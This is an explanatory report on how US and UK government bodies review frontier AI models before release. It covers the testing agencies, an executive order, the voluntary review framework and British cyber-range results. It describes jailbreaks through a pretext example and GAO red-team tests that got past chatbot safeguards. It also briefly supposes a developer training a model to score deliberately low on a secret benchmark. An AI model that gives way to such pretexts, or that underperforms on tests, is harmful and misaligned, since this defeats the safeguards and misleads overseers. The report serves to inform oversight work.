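# Government and industry coordination in the security review of frontier AI models

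## What a security review before release is and who takes part

In a pre-release security review, a government body tests an AI model and its safeguards against misuse before the developer releases the model widely. These reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Testers mainly check whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon.

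Two of the main testing bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both depend on the developer's consent. Normally, the developer gives the testers access to its model, the testers report what they find, and the developer decides whether to release the model. The two sides continue to exchange reports after release. The US government departed from this process in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to take two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline.

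### What each side knows

A developer's staff can run the model with its protections on or off, as often as they like, and can read the logs of what users asked and what the model answered. They also know how the protections work and where the weak points probably are. They usually don't know who is currently planning an attack on a power company, or which step in making a nerve agent has been holding up a foreign weapons programme. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories may know such things, but secrecy rules keep them from emailing the answers to a developer.

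Suppose a model fluently explains a step in producing a pathogen. The developer may not be able to tell whether the explanation is textbook material or the information an attacker lacks. A government specialist could tell at once, but she can't find out that the model gives this answer until the developer lets her test the model.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology justified the new institute by arguing that only governments can run national-security tests, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. It added that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. The department was defending an institute it had created, but its second point is hard to dispute where a company's safety figures come from runs that only the company has seen.

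According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from CAISI's parent body, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed protections. Their agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The exchange creates problems for both sides. A developer that takes part may face probing questions about its model's design and training data, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a federal store of such details would attract hackers. An agency with classified evidence against a model cannot easily show it to the developer, while a developer can say that it found no harm in its private logs. Because of this secrecy, each side can make claims that the other cannot check, and the public cannot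 check either side's claims.

### The terms that reviewers use

A *safeguard* is any measure intended to stop people from using a model for harm. Most users have encountered refusals, such as when a chatbot declines to help someone steal a neighbour's bank password. Developers train their models to refuse, and they also filter requests and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Much of the filtering is done by *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. Like the classifier in an everyday spam filter, they block legitimate messages if set too strictly and let through unwanted ones if set too loosely.

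A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, someone who has failed to get lock-picking instructions from a chatbot might claim to be writing a burglary novel and ask for an accurate scene. The jailbreak is narrow if the story only unlocks advice on locks, and universal if pasting the story in front of any question gets an answer, including questions about explosives and malicious software. Many real jailbreaks will fall somewhere in between, so a tester and a developer could describe the same one very differently.

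*Capability gain* is what a model or a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools already allow. For example, a chatbot that repeats a hobbyist's web page on locks gives a burglar nothing he couldn't get from a search engine, but there is probably a gain if it coaches a complete beginner through an unfamiliar lock, correcting each mistake as he describes it. To measure the gain, a tester must compare how far a person gets with the model to how far the same person would have got without it.

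*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an overseer to find its weak points before an enemy does. Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, did something close to this in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, two using a scenario with an explosive device and two using an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators met safeguards on every platform, including refusals and account suspensions, but got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

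It is unclear how much capability gain that represents. The investigators filled out their attack plans with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use, but an attacker may have been able to find the same information elsewhere. GAO withheld its prompts and its methods of getting past the safeguards, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

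### What the model can do, and how well the safeguards hold

GAO tested the platforms as ordinary users encounter them, with safeguards on. A review can also examine what a model can do without safeguards, which requires a different test.

To measure capability, testers want the model without its refusals and filters, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write an excellent one. To measure the safeguards, they need to attack the product that customers will get, with every filter switched on. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already separated the two in its 2023 plan. One line of testing covered capabilities that a malicious user could exploit, and another covered the security of the system, ranging from attacks on the whole product to close study of single safeguards.

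The danger depends on both what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. A weak model with flimsy safeguards may do little harm, because bypassing them gains an attacker little. If a model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software, a single universal jailbreak could be very serious. To judge a report of a jailbreak or an alarming capability, reviewers therefore need to know both what the jailbreak unlocks and how hard it is for the public to reach that capability.

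Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards, so its capabilities matter most in a security review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly assessed the capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI published their preliminary finding that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

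Neither kind of test can prove that a model is safe. The British department warned at the outset that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work, and it said it would not declare any system "safe". If a tester fails to break a safeguard in two weeks, she has learned only that it withstood two weeks of her effort.

### Who can advise and who can compel

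Normally, the developer decides whether to submit a model for review and when to release it, and government testers can only try to persuade the developer.

CAISI is an adviser in this sense. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 2025) made it the industry's main point of contact in government and assigned it to sign voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations, but gave it no power to block or delay a release. By May 2026, Congress had not given it permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in 2026.

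CAISI's independence is in doubt. The same story cites two unnamed former officials who said CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute its findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it money and prominence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by the news site The Information, also based on unnamed officials, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders have less information than they had in the spring. In August 2026, Congress began asking why publication had stopped.

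In late September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and CAISI became CAISSI. The centre's remit, as given on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word the one from 2025.

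UK AISI can also only advise. Its founding paper says that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. It has since gained standing inside government. In July 2026 it moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. In November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", a letter that The Straits Times covered in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham responded by asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

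Three other US bodies contribute security expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The process that follows is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licences. The administration finished the framework for that process in August but had not published it by September 10, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

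The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding operational directives that require civilian federal agencies to secure their own systems, but it cannot use them on a developer. Its interest in a review is defensive. If a new model finds software flaws faster than people can repair them, CISA wants the repairs to start before the release.

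The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, advises the president on cyber policy, and the NSA's director must consult its head before designating a model. This formal role is modest, but the office's actual role may be larger, since The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as early as April 2026 to help manage CAISI.

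The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can compel a developer to comply with export controls, whereas CAISI needs the developer's agreement. Export controls are legal restrictions on supplying goods or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence. They can also apply to foreign nationals living in the United States, so a licence requirement could in practice force an online service to close if it cannot determine its users' nationalities.

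CAISI and the export-control bureau are both part of the Commerce Department, and the department's 2025 statement lists the bureau among CAISI's regular collaborators. A developer that shows CAISI its model's worst behaviour is therefore showing it to a department that can also restrict the model. The public record doesn't show whether this makes developers less frank, but the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the June 2026 suspension would affect industry's compliance with the voluntary scheme.

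The government can also apply pressure as a customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". During this conflict, Anthropic was negotiating a testing agreement with another part of the government.

### From the pledges of 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview

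The voluntary system began in 2023, when leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would develop their models safely and share details about them with the government. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October. In November, the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Summit, and the US AI Safety Institute opened within NIST, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In April 2024, the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute.

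Later in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service found that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out the other frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed up by May 2026, but the testing still lacked public transparency. NIST said that month that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but this is the agency's own count, and much of the work behind it is not public.

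President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the agreements stayed in place. In June, Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Despite the change in tone, Tom's Hardware judged that the centre's core function of testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same. Britain made a similar change in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

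In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Anthropic was judging its own product, and such an announcement also advertises the product, but UK AISI provided an outside check. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts cited the findings widely.

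CAISI was poorly placed to lead the American response. That same month its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the post after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. By early May the press was reporting that the administration might make pre-release review mandatory because of Mythos, but the order Trump signed on June 2 kept it voluntary.

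## Deciding which models are reviewed and when

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the president gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified test that picks out the models worth reviewing before release, and a voluntary procedure for the companies that build them. The head of the NSA acts for the War Department, and the head of CISA acts for Homeland Security.

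### What section 3 sets up

The test in section 3(a) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring different models in the same way. The tasks are secret, but they might include finding an unknown flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network. A model whose score reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director makes the determination and, under the text in the Federal Register, must consult the president's science adviser and the head of CISA as well as the National Cyber Director. On a strict reading, the director determines only the threshold, and nobody is assigned to apply it to a particular model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, and *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, both assume that the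 director applies it.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order does not cover a model that could help a beginner make a pathogen but is poor at hacking. CAISI can still test such a model under its separate agreements with developers.

Under Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If the government says it does, the developer can give it access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that may use a model ahead of the general public. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

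The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that grants three days still follows the procedure. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Journalists often confuse the two dates. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, for example, O'Brien (2026) counted the 30 days back from the public release.

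Section 3(c), the clause against compulsory licences, gives developers limited protection because it restricts only section 3. Section 5 preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department kept its export controls and used them against Anthropic later that month. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of 3(c) alone.

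The signed order has no provision for what to do if a review goes badly. The day before an earlier draft was due to be signed in May, sources told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that the draft put off this question too. If testers find on day 25 that a model can break into a power company's network, they have no way under section 3 to delay the model's release.

### The draft that Trump abandoned

Trump was due to sign that earlier draft on May 21. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already on planes to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

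Accounts of who changed the president's mind rely mostly on unnamed officials. They say David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called him to pass on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Politico's sources also named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as opponents and OpenAI as a supporter. Another explanation in the press was that the best-known chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

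*Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, published by Gizmodo, prints the leaked draft in full, so it can be compared with the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafters must consult, while the draft listed the director of NIST without the Secretary. BGR's comparison found the same two changes. The other differences in section 3 are stylistic, and the clause against licensing is identical in both. SiliconANGLE described the draft as asking for "at least 90 days", but the leaked text sets 90 days as the maximum.

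Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR. A longer review puts a developer that takes part further behind rivals that don't, and gives reviewers more models to test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would be testing about six models at any one time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews.

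Tech Policy Press noted that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that reviews new medicines before they can be sold. By the time Trump signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony, the White House was playing down the plan. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

### A release calendar

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to trusted partners on March 31, 2027, and to the public two weeks later. Under the order its calendar might look like this:

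| Date | Step | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | The developer asks whether the unfinished model meets the designation | No deadline for the answer |
| March 1 | Government access begins | 30 days at most before partners get the model |
| March 31 | Trusted partners get the model | The developer plans the date |
| April 14 | The public gets the model | Nothing |

Under the abandoned draft, access could have started as early as December 31. With the 14 days that some companies wanted, it would have started on March 17.

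The first step is the least predictable. If the NSA takes until March 10 to answer, the government has only 21 days left, unless the developer postpones the release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider building the access period into their release timelines, but that is hard to do without knowing when the NSA will answer.

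Suppose the developer retrains the model on March 15. The order has no rule for this. If the developer keeps its planned dates, the government has 16 days with the version that customers will use. If the 30 days start again, the partners wait until April 14 and the public probably until the end of April. A developer that expected the 30 days to restart would have a reason to delay useful repairs until after the review.

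A sensible rule would depend on what the retraining was for. If the developer only taught the model to refuse more hacking requests, testers could probably keep most of their capability results and repeat the safeguard tests. If the retraining made the model better at programming, the earlier cyber score would no longer be reliable, and a model that had scored below the threshold might now be above it.

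### Capability, compute or the developer's judgement

A benchmark measures what a model can do, which is what the government cares about, but it has drawbacks as a trigger for review. Testers can only score a model that already exists and that the developer lets them use, so the result comes late in the process. The score also depends on the testers' skill, since a model may fail a task when simply asked to do it but succeed with better tools or more time. A low score can therefore result from weak testing, and a benchmark won't detect dangers that its tasks don't cover.

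Another option is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and they can check that figure against a public threshold themselves.

Training compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. A compute threshold would miss that model, as well as one that became much better at hacking when someone gave it new tools after training. It would also catch very large models that are no good at hacking.

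The government could also leave the decision to the developer, who sees the model first and knows it best. NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Astra* that OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with a critical level of cyber capability. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview based on its own assessment. But a company has a financial interest in the release date, and its rivals may set a different threshold. A company that never tests for a dangerous capability will also have none to report.

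The order formally selects models by measured capability, but it also relies on developers' judgement, because the NSA cannot score a model that nobody has brought to it. A public compute threshold could help developers judge when to ask for a designation, and the benchmark score could then determine whether the model receives one. Small, capable models would still go unreviewed unless their developers came forward.

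### Working to a secret threshold

Suppose a company's last model solved 55 of 100 public hacking exercises and its new one solves 70. The NSA's threshold might correspond to a score of 60 or 90, so the company can't tell whether the new model crosses it. Section 3(b)(i) allows the company to ask, but asking means telling an intelligence agency about an unreleased product and waiting for an answer before setting a release date.

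The NSA's decision about a model may not help the company much. The company cannot rerun the test to check the result if its model is designated. If the model isn't designated, the company may not learn how close it came, so it can't tell whether next month's update will exceed the threshold. The agencies also have to "maintain" the benchmark, which suggests that the threshold will change as models improve.

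The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This could solve much of the problem for a company that the officials trust. But the officials decide what to share and with whom, and large developers whose staff already hold security clearances will probably learn more than small ones. Because the procedure is voluntary, a company that guesses wrong breaks no law, but it may still end up explaining to the government why it released a model that officials think they should have seen.

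### The framework of August 2026

The 60-day deadline was August 1. Two days later, a White House official said the framework, the voluntary procedure under section 3(b), "was complete by the deadline", Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. An official also confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

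On August 4, officials went through the document with company staff. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller companies. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies attended.

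Almost everything known about the document's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios reported in September that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so many of these people may be working from memory (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Their accounts agree on the main points, but Axios published most of these first, and later reports partly repeat its coverage.

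*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A closed-source model is one that people can use only through a service run by the developer or its partners. There is no clear definition of state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean".

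It is unclear how this description fits with the classified benchmark. "State of the art" is an odd standard for a security review, because it depends on what competitors have built. A model that leads the field today might no longer qualify in a year, and another company could then release an equally capable one without review, even though it would be just as useful to a hacker. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

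The framework leaves out open models. This is a serious gap because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a warning before release matters more than it does for a closed model. Still, a voluntary American procedure was unlikely to attract the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models. The consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those models. Some American developers of open models told Nolan they worry that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

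Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. A nearly finished model is less likely to change during a review, but its developer has less time to fix what the testers find. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. The leaked wording is unclear about whose employees these are, but Nolan took it to mean the developer's own, which would restrict a company's internal use of a model before release.

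It is also unclear who does the reviewing. Axios' sources described a group of officials from across the administration. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). That aim is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance in June that it would not oversee all new models.

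CBS News found on September 10 that the framework was still not public, and the White House appears not to have published it since. In early December, officials met AI companies to set deadlines for a separate accord on the companies' internal controls, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The argument over secrecy

The administration has not publicly explained why it is withholding the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

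There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Its tasks could show a foreign intelligence service which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to do badly on them or to score just below the threshold. Companies may also be more willing to discuss their security arrangements in private.

These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing which office a developer should contact, how quickly it must reply or whether retraining restarts the clock. The White House could publish those rules and withhold the sensitive parts of the framework. Currently, companies outside the process cannot prepare for it, and America's allies are also guessing about the rules, as Axios pointed out in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

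Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know its contents. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to review the models openly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework.

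According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a thorough review from a cursory one. They cannot rely on CAISI's own reports instead, because officials told the centre to pause them while the government put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo covered in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

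In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a partial remedy that would leave the benchmark classified. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. These centers would assess the models, but the agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

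Such laboratories already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. However, they are dependent on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at catching technical errors in a designation, but less suited to challenging the NSA's choice of threshold. An extra assessor would also take up time in a review that lasts 30 days at most. The federation acknowledges this drawback but considers it manageable.

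### Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice

The procedure is voluntary, and the order contains no penalty for developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order could leave gaps in coverage if major developers declined.

The large developers have acted as if they could not realistically decline. In late June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien reported that OpenAI did this at the administration's request. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had in effect banned Anthropic's newest models, so OpenAI knew the government was prepared to take such a step.

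OpenAI was more positive about the review of Astra. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive" and said of taking part, "But we of course did it," according to NDTV Profit. He may have found the review useful, but a company afraid to refuse might say the same thing. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

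Officials don't always describe the reviews as optional. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testers until the US government had tested them, and a senior official later called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

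The review scheme is voluntary in law, but the few companies at the frontier take a risk they cannot measure if they refuse. They sell to the government, depend on its goodwill over exports, and have seen it take a competitor's models off the market. A company with a less advanced model, or an open one, can probably release it without hearing from anyone about a review.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the May draft partly by arguing that, without an order, the government would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. A written framework should at least give developers settled rules to point to when officials ask for more. But developers can't easily cite the rules in public, because they were not allowed to copy the document that contains them.

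## Giving government testers access and running the tests

CAISI had been testing models under voluntary agreements for almost two years when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to MeriTalk, it renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

### What the agreements provide for

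The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research. NIST said in its press release that exchanging information would lead to "voluntary product improvements" and help the government follow the international competition in AI.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from different agencies who give feedback on the tests. Evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests too, which helps because CAISI is too small to employ a specialist for every danger. To find out whether a model's advice on nerve agents would help an attacker, for example, CAISI can ask a chemist from another department to judge the answers. If the questions are secret, it can run the test in a classified setting.

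NIST reported more than 40 evaluations but did not explain what it counts as one, so the total is of little help in judging how thorough they were. An evaluation could be an afternoon of standard questions or a month of attacks by specialists. A few are public. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute published joint pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AISI lists on its blog. CAISI also tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of the two models the government ordered offline in June 2026.

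UK AISI has its own agreements with developers. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did. It publishes many more of its results than CAISI, so most of the available figures on government testing are British.

RUSI, a defence think tank in London, studied how outside testers get access to frontier models (RUSI, 2026). According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps that state-sponsored*, the study found that the terms of access vary enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, and that the parties have no agreed vocabulary for them. Two institutes can therefore both say they had "access" to a model when one had far more than the other.

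### What the two sides settle before a test

When a developer agrees to let CAISI test a model before release, the two sides still have to choose which version to test. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. For a model planned for release in April, the developer could hand over a checkpoint in February, but the results would apply only to that checkpoint, and the released model might be more capable. Waiting for the final version avoids this but leaves less time to fix any problems the tests find.

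They also have to decide whether to test the model's capabilities with the safeguards off, the safeguards themselves, or both, ideally on the same version.

A test of safeguards is more informative if the testers know how the safeguards work. AISI wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. If a team with this knowledge fails to break a filter, an outsider with the same skill and time will probably fail too. The developer learns much less when a team without this knowledge fails, because a criminal might be luckier or more patient.

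In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements giving deeper access to four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what an evaluator needs, it can get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator can use the training data to check whether a model scored well on a test because it had already seen the answers, and a series of checkpoints to find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared. NIST mentioned no comparable access in its May release, although CAISI may get such access without announcing it.

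The parties then need to agree on how much time and computing power the tests will use. Testers measure a model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes, and usually limit the number for each attempt. If a model fails under a low limit, testers cannot conclude that it would also fail under a higher one.

They also need to settle who will see the results. If only the agency and the developer do, everyone else has to trust them. If the agency plans to publish, the developer will probably want to check the draft for trade secrets. Readers then need to know whether the developer could also change the findings.

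A developer's most valuable trade secret is its model's weights, the numbers produced by expensive training. Testers who connect to the developer's servers never hold the weights, but the developer may be able to read their questions, which is a problem if the questions draw on classified intelligence. Testing inside a classified government facility keeps the questions secret, but the developer may have to trust the government with a copy of the model.

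### What the British cyber tests found

UK AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works as an *agent*, meaning it plans and carries out a long task on its own with software tools. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

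In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower.

Ten attempts with each version are too few to tell whether the success rate on The Last Ones really doubled. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true success rate probably lies, runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The ranges overlap, so both versions could have a true success rate of, say, 45%. In that case, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance in roughly one comparison out of four. The institute would need about 40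 attempts with each version to reliably distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

The newer checkpoint probably is better, because it also solved Cooling Tower. But the increase from 3 to 6 is not enough to conclude that the model became twice as good in a month. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are also unstable. The institute first reported 2 successes in 10 on The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and then reported 3 in 10 in its May post.

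By December the institute had a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026). The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

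| Model | Simulation | Attempts solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, May figure | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
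| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals account only for chance, not for differences between the simulation and a real network, which may matter more. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

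Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The institute plans to correct this and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

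Press coverage made the result look even more dramatic. TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* put GPT-6.2 Astra's time at 5 hours 18 minutes and its cost at $50. That was presumably its fastest run, because the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

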